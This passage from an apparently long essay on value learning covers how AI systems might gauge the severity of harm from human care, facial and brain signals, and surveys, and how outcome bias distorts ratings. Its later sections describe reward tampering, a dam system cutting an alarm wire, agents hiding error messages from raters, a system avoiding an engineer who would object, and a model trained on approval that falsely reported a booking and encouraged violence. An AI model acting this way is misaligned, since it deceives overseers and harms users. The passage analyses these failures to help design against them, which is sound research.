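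The larger limits are that this was a toy world, that the player entered the level of care explicitly, and that the only human subject had helped design the experiment and knew the true penalty. Outside a game, a learner would have to infer care from behaviour, and Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed. It would also need to know how burdensome care is for the person. Someone with time to spare, who finds care half as burdensome, will choose one level more, and the learner will think the loss is twice as large. An error of that size matters little when the question is whether the loss is 50 or 1,000. Care also depends on what a person believes, so an operator who wrongly thinks a robot's brakes are faulty will creep past the boxes too.

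### Learning fear from others

Animals seem to learn about mortal danger in a similar way. Hanslope and Aitchison note that a young animal can learn to fear a predator without seeing it attack, often after watching a parent's frightened reaction just once. The psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys, which had no fear of snakes, came to fear them after watching wild-reared monkeys react to snakes with fear.

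In related experiments, monkeys that saw the same fear apparently directed at flowers did not learn to fear flowers, so they probably relied on an inherited readiness to fear some things more than others. An artificial learner would need a similar starting point to learn as quickly, but that might make it slow to learn about dangers that look as harmless as a flower.

### What faces and brain signals add

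People can show care through their actions only when they are in control. Someone watching a system act can't slow it down, but their face or brain activity may show what they think of its actions. Most of the evidence is about whether researchers can detect a bad event at all.

After guessing at viewers' faces themselves, Cui and Zhang's team trained a neural network to read them. The network ranked the simulated taxi's three kinds of event better than chance. When 10 new people watched the taxi, it used their live reactions to do better than a random driver in nine of the 10 cases. The team also used the network to rank eight attempts by a rubbish-sorting robot. Averaged over viewers, its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

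Severity was harder to read from people's reactions. Cui and colleagues recorded when viewers frowned, nodded, smiled and made other gestures. For most gestures, the pattern around a crash that cost $5 was very similar to the pattern around one that cost $1.

A much larger study had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a video-game character by pressing keys for approval or disapproval. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, then trained a network to predict from each visitor's face which kind of key they had pressed. It was most accurate for visitors who were competing and had heard that the character would learn from their expressions, probably because they exaggerated those expressions. The network predicted only approval or disapproval, not how strong it was. If faces reveal no more than that, a system that learns from them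 loses useful information, because in simulations, characters that learned from the full strength of the keypress feedback recovered from a mid-training decline, while those that learned only whether it was positive or negative did not.

Brain signals are harder to fake. When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp pick up a pattern called an error-related potential within about half a second. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded this signal from people watching software play simple games, and used it to train game-playing agents up to 2.25 times as fast. A decoder trained on one game also worked on another. The signal is useful partly because people label errors badly by hand. In a separate test with 1.5 seconds per move, even the people who kept up caught only 53% of an agent's wrong moves.

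Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used the same kind of signal to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Late in training the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 54% for an arm with a detailed hand-written reward and 0% for one with only rewards for success and penalties for collisions. The brain recordings came from an earlier experiment with 12 people, so nobody was reacting to this arm. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also found that signals from nearly all of 12 people sped up learning, including some that were hard to decode.

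Kim and colleagues define the reward as one minus the decoded probability that the person noticed an error. That is a sensible measure of whether something went wrong, but not of how serious it was. If the decoder is certain of an error, the reward is zero whether the arm has scratched a table or crushed someone's hand.

Spüler and Niethammer (2015), in *Error-related potentials during continuous feedback*, directly tested whether brain signals show how severe an error is. Ten people steered a cursor away from falling blocks, and every few seconds the game sent the cursor off course by 45, 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers could detect collisions and steering faults from the signals, but could not tell large faults from small ones.

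| Signal | Telling good from bad | Telling how bad |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of museum visitors | 66–78% correct | Not tested |
| Brain signals while watching games | 0.77–0.89 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 | Not tested directly |
| Brain signals while watching a robot | Mostly 70–90% correct | Not tested |
| Brain signals while steering a cursor | 64–76% correct | 47–51% correct, where guessing scores 50% |

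Brain signals may still carry information about severity. Ten people is a small sample, and a cursor that goes backwards for two seconds isn't obviously worse than one that veers sideways. *Action Monitoring Cortical Activity Coupled to Submovements* found that a similar brain response did grow with the size of the cursor's deviation while people were moving it. But it also cites earlier work in which the response did not grow with the error when people weren't moving, as is usually the case for a bystander watching an AI system. Xu and colleagues found a hint of a difference among bystanders. Their decoder recognised wrong moves 77% of the time and failures to move 72% of the time, and they suggest that some errors matter more to people and produce a clearer response.

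### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies shows whether a learner can read severity from the way people normally behave when a lot is at stake. A better experiment would have people steer a real robot arm past a glass tank. Each participant would receive $1,000 at the start and learn how much of it they would lose if the arm touched the tank, from ten cents to the full amount. The tank and the task would look the same to everyone, so the learner could estimate the stake only from what each person did. The learner would see speed, distance from the tank, pauses and second looks, and in some sessions faces and brain signals, but participants would have no bar for entering a level of care.

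The researchers would separately vary how often the arm slipped and how much participants earned for finishing quickly, because both affect how careful people are. They would train the learner on some participants at the lower stakes, then test it on new participants at the higher ones. If people behave like the player in the cliff game, each doubling of the stake should add about the same amount of care, and the learner should estimate the stake to within a factor of two or three. If people are no more careful with $1,000 than with $50, the learner will underestimate large losses as badly as one that learns from comparisons.

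Some sessions could also usefully include a harmless but frightening spider beside the tank. A learner that interpreted the participants' nervousness as a sign of high stakes would be measuring fear instead of the severity of the harm.

Losing $1,000 is still not a catastrophe, and researchers can't ethically expose people to one. But they could study a wider range of potential harms using records of professionals who handle dangers of very different sizes, such as tanker drivers who carry milk one day and petrol the next on the same road.

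### Catastrophes that nobody has experienced

People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to react to, which de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. For example, nobody can show how careful they would be around a danger that has never existed. Statistics can help when there are similar cases, as when a music service predicts that someone will like a new band. They help least with unprecedented events, and a more capable system can cause more of those.

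People can predict each other's values in new situations. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as health. People have reasons for their values, so a system with a model of those reasons can use the values it has already learned to infer others.

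His other example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A system that learns only a utility function may conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, whereas one that represents her reasons can infer that she wants to avoid flu and would probably welcome another way to do so.

De Font-Reaulx gives a formula for this kind of inference. Suppose an outcome $o$ would affect other things, $x_1$ to $x_n$, that a person cares about. Then, slightly rearranged,

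$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i}\big[V(x_i)-V(\neg x_i)\big]\big[P(x_i\mid o)-P(x_i\mid\neg o)\big]$$

where $r(o)$ is whatever value the outcome has in itself, $\neg x_i$ means that $x_i$ doesn't happen, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

Imagine that a new kind of algae could poison the reservoir behind the dam. Nobody has ever seen it, so nobody has ever protested about it. But the system knows that having clean water rather than none is worth 500 to the residents, and that having an open hospital rather than a closed one is worth 300. If the residents believe that the algae would cut the chance of clean water from 99.9% to 20% and the chance of an open hospital from 99.9% to 60%, then

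$$V(\text{algae})=500\times(0.20-0.999)+300\times(0.60-0.999)\approx-519$$

The system can therefore treat the algae as a catastrophe before it appears. But if clean water is valuable partly because it keeps the hospital open, this simple sum counts some of the harm twice.

The result also depends on how accurate the numbers that go into it are. A system that learned only from comparisons could infer that the residents prefer clean water, but not whether it was worth 5 or 500 to them, so its score for the algae would be just as uncertain. Measuring the severity of familiar losses, through gambles or the care people take to avoid them, therefore helps even with unprecedented catastrophes.

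The formula also takes the residents' beliefs as inputs, and those may be wrong. If they think the algae is harmless, the formula gives it a value of about zero. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a smoker who believes smoking is safe, and leaves open whether a system should go by what the person wants or by what they would want if they knew the facts. When a danger is completely new, most people's beliefs about it will be poorly informed, so a system that has to score it must choose between the two.

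## How people judge very large harms

Designers can also ask people directly about catastrophes that have never happened. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how bad human extinction would be and how much effort its prevention deserves. The answers change a great deal with the wording of the question, so a system that took any one answer at face value could make a very large mistake.

### Losing most of humanity or all of it

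The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought going from 99% to 100% was a greater loss than going from peace to 99%, because only extinction would also end humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this question to the public as part of a set of surveys with 2,507 participants. They replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and 99% with 80%, which makes recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best of the three outcomes and extinction as the worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. The researchers classed those who chose the second difference as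 finding extinction uniquely bad.

Other groups answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third version included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long future without war, crime or depression if humanity survived.

| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
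|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

In the US replication, which surveyed 855 people, only the answers to the sterilisation version did not differ reliably from those to the plain version. Among Oxford students, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version, and 77% did in the version with the very good future. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

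Suppose a value learner scores no catastrophe at 0 and the loss of 80% of humanity at −80. Someone who thinks the step from no deaths to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to extinction must score extinction between −80 and −160. Someone who finds extinction uniquely bad must score it below −160, but their answer doesn't show how far below. Counting only the people who die gives extinction a score of −100. Including future people, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of $10^{16}$ future lives, gives a score of about −125 million.

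Suppose the system has to accept either a 1% chance of extinction or a 2% chance of losing 80% of humanity. The second risk has an expected score of $0.02\times(-80)=-1.6$, so the system should choose the risk of extinction only if extinction scores above −160. It will choose the risk of extinction if it follows the majority of people who answered the plain question, but the second risk if it follows the majority of those who read about a very good future.

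A short reminder about the long term doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, so Schubert and colleagues think that many who answered without the reminder had overlooked the long term. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to hold this view. But half of the British participants who read the reminder still didn't, and they may care more about people who would die than about people who would never be born. In a separate American survey, participants were close to neutral on whether an extra happy person makes the world better.

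Their answers may also depend on whether they believe humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people. Only those given the reminder were told that it could. Someone who expects the survivors to die out anyway will see little difference between losing 80% and losing 100%, however much she values the future. People may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers wanted.

Follow-up questions could separate these explanations. The interviewer could ask a respondent whether she expects humanity to recover and how good she expects the future to be, then ask her to suppose that recovery is certain. If her answer changes, the interviewer could show her both answers and ask which she stands by. Another group should read an equally vivid reminder of the victims. If people's answers shift toward whatever they were reminded of, they probably have no settled view. It would also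 help to ask people to compare painless extinction with a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but allows recovery, a question Schubert and colleagues asked only of people already devoted to preventing extinction.

### When extinction competes with healthcare

People who agree that extinction would be terrible may still not want to spend much on preventing it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 people in the United States and 143 in China how likely extinction was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority.

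| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| People whose required chance was above their estimate | 71% | 64% |

Yet 63% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". By their own figures, 71% didn't think extinction was likely enough to justify that, so at least a third of the sample must be in both groups.

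It is easy to agree that extinction matters when there are no other issues to compare it with. When Coleman and colleagues asked another 251 Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. A system that learned from the agreement question would put extinction first, while one that learned from the ranking would put it sixth.

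The researchers then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required before making it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it made no reliable difference to how they weighed preventing extinction against five current issues. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favour preventing extinction, they averaged 0.64, compared with 0.54 for people who hadn't considered the city.

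Even 9.5% is hard to reconcile with counting expected deaths. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. Someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should therefore put extinction first if its chance were one in 8,000, or about 0.01%.

In another experiment, with 568 Americans, teaching people to multiply a probability by the size of a loss barely changed their priorities. Half of them spent 10 to 15 minutes learning the method, practising on examples such as a volcano that probably won't erupt but would kill thousands if it did. Most of this group (85%) got at least two of three practice problems right, and the researchers told them to use the method for the remaining questions. Their median required chance was 20%, compared with 22% for the untrained group. The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12%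 to 5%, so even more of them thought extinction too unlikely to come first.

The untrained groups in the two experiments also leaned in opposite directions. The group in the city experiment averaged 0.54 in favour of preventing extinction, while the group in the training experiment averaged 0.68 in favour of the current issues. The order of the questions may explain the difference. People in the city experiment set their priorities before estimating how likely extinction was, while people in the training experiment set theirs afterwards. Nobody varied the order deliberately, so there may be another cause.

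Putting healthcare first may express a value, such as a duty to relieve suffering that is already happening. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine this closely. It may also be an oversight, if participants learned the method but didn't see how it applied to extinction. Or people may doubt that the money would achieve much. In the first US survey, 92% thought that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but the researchers didn't ask by how much. Someone who thinks a trillion dollars would lower the risk by one part in a billion might fear extinction very much and still prefer to spend the money on healthcare.

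A better question would therefore specify what the money buys. For example, a budget could either save a million patients or lower the chance of extinction this century from 5% to 4%, preventing about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. If someone chooses the patients, the interviewer could move the extinction risk to next year. If she then changes her mind, that would suggest she was discounting a distant danger. If she still chooses the patients after seeing the expected deaths, she may be rejecting expected value as a guide, and more training would not be a good reason to overrule her.

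### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The city question is a version of a technique that researchers use against scope insensitivity, the tendency to give much the same answer however many victims there are. The classic experiment followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected officials to use surveys to put a price on the damage, and hired a research group to study how reliable such surveys were. (One of the group later wrote that Exxon didn't influence the work.)

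In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked people at two shopping malls how much they would pay to prevent the deaths of migratory waterfowl. They asked each person about only one number of birds.

| Birds saved | People asked | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
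| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

A learner would value each bird about 90 times as highly if it calculated the value from the smallest rescue rather than the largest. *Beyond ordinal scales* (2025) considers people's insensitivity to numbers well established, but notes that researchers still debate how strong it is.

Some people may mean their answers. If they care about the survival of a species and all three numbers are small compared with its population, they have no reason to pay 100 times as much for the largest rescue. Others may want to give a fixed amount to a good cause. But many people probably picture one oil-soaked bird and respond to that image. *Frozen by stress* (2019) describes an experiment in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotional way offered about as much to save one as to save four. The paper also cites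 evidence that reminders of death make people less sensitive to numbers, which is worrying because a survey about catastrophes will almost inevitably mention death.

To find out what someone means, an interviewer could show her all three rescues together, with the number of animals in each and the share of the species that number represents, and ask her to divide a fixed budget among them. If she gives the same amount to each and explains that she is paying to protect the species, the system should believe her. If she gives far more to the largest, she probably overlooked the number before. But she may have given more only because seeing the numbers side by side made her think she was expected to. The interviewer could ask her to explain her choice to help determine whether she had changed her mind or was just being cooperative.

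### When a sound decision ends badly

The judgements discussed so far are about imagined outcomes. A system would also receive judgements of its own decisions, often after everybody knows how they turned out. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result depended on luck.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988 with 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of the experiment with 692. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his doctor decides to go ahead. Participants learned either that the operation succeeded or that it failed, then rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly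 correct).

The operation is a good bet. If survivors live to 70 on average, it gives the man

$$0.92\times15+0.08\times0=13.8$$

more years in expectation, compared with 10 without it, and much less pain. Yet the average rating was 1.78 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

Suppose a hospital trains a system on ratings like these. A second operation offers the same benefits as the first but kills 40% of patients, so it is a bad choice, with an expected value of 9 years. Raters mark it one point lower than the first operation when the results are the same. If the safer operation fails and the riskier one succeeds, the safer one will be rated 0.68 and the riskier one 0.78. A reward model trained on those two cases would score the riskier operation higher, even though it kills five times as many people.

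Averaging ratings from thousands of patients would correct this, giving the safer operation about 1.7 and the riskier one about 0.3. But a system can't collect ratings from thousands of catastrophes. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster has a 61% chance of getting through 500 uses without one, and it would receive favourable ratings the whole time. A careful plan that went wrong once might never be tried again.

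Not all of these ratings come from oversight. When asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they should take the outcome into account, participants gave an average of about 4.3. For someone who believes that, a lower rating after a death may express a standard. But 44 people said the outcome probably or definitely shouldn't count, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). This small group was making a mistake by its own standard.

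The simplest safeguard is to collect the rating before anyone knows the result. Where that is impossible, the interviewer can ask the same person to rate the decision again with the opposite result. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (2021) describes a study that did this for 10 decisions, with a week between the two sessions, and measured each person's bias by how much their ratings changed. A learner could use such a measure to adjust that person's later ratings. The learner should also separate judgments of the outcome from judgments of the decision, because anger after a patient's death is good evidence that the death was bad but weak evidence that the operation was a mistake.

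### Judging one flood or comparing two

People condemn unlucky decisions partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) describe Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection since then and hasn't needed it. This year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. The river stays low in one ending, but in the other, a downpour that nobody predicted floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

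People who read about the deaths judged that the flood had been more likely, and rated Ms Russel as more negligent and more blameworthy. The researchers' analysis suggests that most of the extra blame came from the higher perceived risk. Perceived risk and negligence explained only about a third of the extra punishment, so people seem to punish partly for the harm itself.

Revising the odds after a flood isn't always a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, which averages 10.5%. After a flood, the probability that the risk was 20% becomes

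$$\frac{0.5\times0.20}{0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.01}\approx95\%$$

and the average rises to about 19%. So a reader who knows little about the river should indeed think it more dangerous after a flood. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, point out that this doesn't make Ms Russel more negligent, because negligence depends on what someone should have known at the time. Nobes and colleagues (2023) also found that worse outcomes lead to more blame mainly because people see the person as more negligent, and they discuss whether this is hindsight bias or reasonable updating.

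Telling people the odds should help them judge a risk separately from its outcome. If an expert has said that the risk of a flood was 2%, one flood gives a reader little reason to raise that estimate. Of the corrections that Kneer and Skoczeń tried, giving people an expert's figure worked best. Asking people to judge the odds before learning the outcome, or to imagine how else things could have turned out, helped somewhat less.

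Another test is to show people both endings of the same story. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases where people seem to deserve different judgements because of something they couldn't control, such as the weather. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* (Skoczeń, 2023) uses a story about Anna, who poisons a neighbour's tree, regrets it and applies an antidote, which either works or fails. Among people who read only one ending, failure raised blame by 0.62 standard deviations and punishment by 0.79. Among people who read both, the differences shrank to 0.20 and 0.31, with 83% giving exactly the same blame for each ending and 64% the same punishment. Kneer and Machery had found a similar pattern with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old beside a full bath and returns to find him either drowned or safe.

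People mostly seem to correct the effect of luck on blame once they notice it. Punishment is less clear, since about a third of Skoczeń's participants still wanted different punishments after seeing both endings. A system that learns from people's reactions will usually have reactions to only one ending, because the other never happened.

Max and Uhl (2023), in *Moral luck in investment contexts*, found some evidence on the other side. They had 368 Americans rate the morality of an investment, then told them how it had performed and let them reconsider. After learning of a loss, participants moved their ratings about 5 points towards "immoral" on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 1 point after a profit. Max and Uhl conclude that people do this consciously. But the story gave no odds, so participants could reasonably have taken a loss as a sign that the investment was riskier than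 it had seemed, and the invitation to reconsider may have encouraged some of them to change their answers. Repeating the study with stated odds, and asking participants whether a luckier investor would deserve a better rating, would show how much of the change they would defend.

Levy (2015), in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, offers an evolutionary explanation for why people feel that someone who causes more harm deserves more blame. People often hide their intentions, so the harm someone causes is useful evidence of what they meant to do. Levy suggests that evolution built this inference into blame, which is why the feeling persists even when people know that two people had the same intentions. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, also describe people inferring someone's mental state from the outcome. Levy argues that people should set the feeling aside when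 they have better evidence of what someone knew and intended.

An AI system could often supply part of the evidence needed to judge its decisions, because it can record the information it had and the probability it gave to each outcome. If it opened a dam's gates after estimating a 0.1% risk of flooding a town, and the town flooded, reviewers could compare that case with one where the same decision left the town dry. They could then say whether 0.1% was too great a risk to take, which is what the system most needs to learn. But they would need an independent estimate of the risk, because the system could otherwise excuse any disaster by claiming that it had been unlikely.

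## What if the system can shape or hide what people react to?

People can judge a decision only by what they know about it, and the system may control much of what they know. Suppose designers train the dam's system to keep complaints to a minimum. It could do that by keeping water out of the town, but also by flooding the town at night and blaming a burst pipe, or by blocking the number that residents call. Hiding the cause of a flood or blocking complaints may well be easier than preventing floods.

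### The strawberry and the button

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why training examples don't determine whether a system learns to pursue an outcome or people's reaction to it. In its example, designers want a system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. During training, one person places objects there and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Later, the system can supply its own objects. A convincing plastic strawberry would get her to press the button, and a small robot could run over and press it without her.

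If the system is clever enough, more examples make the problem worse. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A rule about whatever gets the button pressed explains that label and a rule about strawberries doesn't, so the button rule predicts the labels best. A system might learn the intended rule while it understands only fruit, then switch once it understands people. Having a supervisor overrule fake strawberries doesn't solve this, because the system can fool or bypass the supervisor too.

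The system also cannot safely find out by experiment which rule its designers meant. If it presses the button when no strawberry is present, it gets a positive label, which seems to confirm that only the button matters. Arbital suggests the system should instead describe the possible goals to people and ask which one they intended.

### Cutting the siren's wire

A value learner is supposed to avoid this problem by treating a reaction as evidence about what people want, but it also needs a correct model of how the reaction comes about. In the original dam example, suppose the system can cut the siren's wire before it releases the water.

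| Plan | Value if the system reads all silence the same way | Value if it allows for the cut wire |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Announce the release and stop if there is an alarm | +9.0 | +9.0 |
| Cut the wire, then release | +9.6 | +1.9 |

In the middle column, the system correctly predicts that it will hear nothing after it cuts the wire. Applying its usual rule to this silence lowers the probability of a flood from 1% to 0.05%, so cutting the wire looks like the best plan. In the right-hand column, the system gives this silence no weight, so the probability stays at 1% and listening is the better plan.

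Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this mistake in general. (Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal.) A person with the true utility function $u^*$ would give a state of the world $s$ the reward $u^*(s)$. The system receives only $r=d_s(u^*(s))$, where $d_s$ describes what happens to the signal on the way. A working sensor passes the reward on unchanged, while a rigged one might turn every reward into 1. A system that uses the reward as evidence about $u^*$ but ignores $d_s$ gives an action $a$ the value

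$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

Here $B$ is the system's prediction of what will happen and what reward it will see, and $C$ is its belief about utility functions. After seeing a reward of $r$ in a state, the system keeps only the utility functions that give that state a score of exactly $r$. The inner sum therefore always equals $r$, so the system maximises the reward signal as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

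In their example, a chess-playing system assigns a two-thirds probability to people scoring a loss at −1 and a one-third probability to people scoring it at +1. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report +1, it would become certain that people wanted it to lose, because only the second possibility can explain that report. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1, the highest possible.

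Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to make the system compare two of its own predictions before it acts. One is how likely each reward would be if the signal were honest, $C(r\mid s)$, and the other is how likely the system actually is to see it, $B(r\mid s)$. The system may act only if the two match in every state that might result. An honest signal would give +1 for a loss with probability one-third, but the rigged sensor would make +1 certain, so the rule forbids the plan. They prove that for every action the rule allows, the value becomes

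$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward signal no longer appears in the calculation. Losing is now worth $\tfrac23\times(-1)+\tfrac13\times1=-\tfrac13$, so the system has no reason to lose on purpose. The designers don't have to list the ways of rigging a sensor, which would be very hard.

The proof covers only one action followed by one reward. It also requires the system's two sets of predictions to agree whenever the signal is accurate, and it is still an open question how to guarantee this. The rule can also miss a broken sensor. For example, if the system is sure that nobody would raise an alarm, the silence of a broken siren matches its predictions.

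In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) identify conditions under which a value learner's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. The feedback must affect the world only through what the system learns from it. It must provide information only about what people want, not about what will happen next. People must also not care about the feedback itself.

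A flood alarm violates all three conditions. It sends people to high ground, reveals the engineers' gauge readings, and frightens everyone who hears it. A system that aims to spare people pointless panic could therefore have a reason to suppress an alarm it judged false. Everitt and colleagues note that even seeking better information can be dangerous if the system gets it by interrogating people by force.

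They also point out that the Boltzmann formula describes people pursuing what they want, so it doesn't cover reactions the system has tampered with. The system can't learn the right model of those reactions from experience, because it never observes the true reward. Its designers have to supply that model.

### Choosing whom to ask

A system can also bias what it learns without faking anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will ask one parent which career to value and accept the answer. The child would earn 10 points for becoming a banker if banking is the right goal, but only 1 point for becoming a doctor if medicine is. How far the child can bias the answer by choosing which parent to ask depends on what each parent would say.

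| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either answer equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Either answer, independently of each other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is unriggable if no way of behaving changes the goal that the learner expects to end up with, on average. If $P(h\mid\pi)$ is the probability of a complete history $h$ under a policy $\pi$, and $e(h)$ is the average of the reward functions the learner would then consider possible, the condition is that

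$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,e(h)\quad\text{is the same for every }\pi$$

Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition: facts about the world determine the right goal, and the learner can only discover them.

The stricter condition matters because a learner can exploit a process that is merely unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a system plays at chess, and it earns a point if that side wins. Before the toss, the system can change the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The chance that a white win earns the point is still 50%, but the system can now always earn it by losing, which is much easier than winning.

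With riggable learning, the system may avoid asking at all. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would say "doctor", and the learner could predict this. But until it asked, it gave each career equal weight, so it took the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 points by its own measure and −0.1 by its parents' standard. Similarly, a company's AI system might avoid consulting the one engineer who is sure to object.

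A system that updates by Bayes's rule with a correct human model can't gain in this way. In the dam example, an alarm raises the probability of a flood and silence lowers it, but the average is still the original 1%:

$$0.059\times16.1\%+0.941\times0.05\%\approx1\%$$

If the system consulted a complacent engineer instead, it would give his silence less weight, and the average would again be 1%.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers could tell the system to pursue the goal they would have written down an hour from now if they had never switched it on. The system could forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what they would have written. But such a system may also ignore real corrections. If it creates a new danger and people protest, the system might disregard the protest because it would never have happened with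 the system switched off.

They conclude that if people can modify a learning process while the system is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want to keep correcting a system will therefore probably have to accept some risk that the system will steer those corrections.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Training can reward concealment even when the system doesn't influence anyone. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an AI assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install a second program. Success would bring the total to 11 and failure to −4. The assistant can also use a command that hides any error message, but a hidden failure would bring the total to −5 because people dislike concealment. If the installation works half the time, trying openly averages 3.5 points and trying with errors hidden averages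 3.0, so the assistant should try openly.

However, the rater sees only a log. After a hidden failure, the log shows the driver and nothing else, exactly as if the assistant had stopped there. A rater who thinks each explanation equally likely will score that log at

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(-5)=-2$$

which is better than the −4 for a failure that the assistant reports. Training on such ratings will favour concealment unless the raters are very suspicious.

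| Rater's suspicion that a bare log hides a failure | Apparent value of hiding errors | Apparent value of trying openly | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 3.5 | hiding |
| 50% | 4.5 | 3.5 | hiding |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3.5 | openness |

The switch comes at about 83%. Very suspicious raters cause a different problem. If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver and keep its 1 point. But a rater who is 90% suspicious would score the bare log at −4.4, so training favours an open attempt worth −2.5, just to show that the assistant is hiding nothing.

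The paper proves that training can go wrong in only two ways in this setting. If what raters see depends only on what happened, and training settles on behaviour that isn't actually the best, then the system makes raters overestimate it more than the best behaviour would, or it performs worse in order to stop them underestimating it.

Silence is ambiguous in the same way as the bare log. If the dam's system hears nothing from the town after a release, the residents may be content, or they may be asleep and unaware of the water, or unable to call. Suppose residents would report 95% of floods if the phones always worked, but three floods in five knock the phones out. Residents then report only 38% of floods, and the probability of a flood given silence is about 0.65%, roughly twelve times what it would be if the phones always worked. If every flood cut the phones, silence would be slight evidence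 that a flood had happened.

A regular call from the town confirming that all is well would help, because the system could treat a missed call as an alarm. The call wouldn't help if the caller hadn't noticed the harm.

### What happens when developers train on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested these concerns in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by repeatedly training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those simulated users approved of encouragement.

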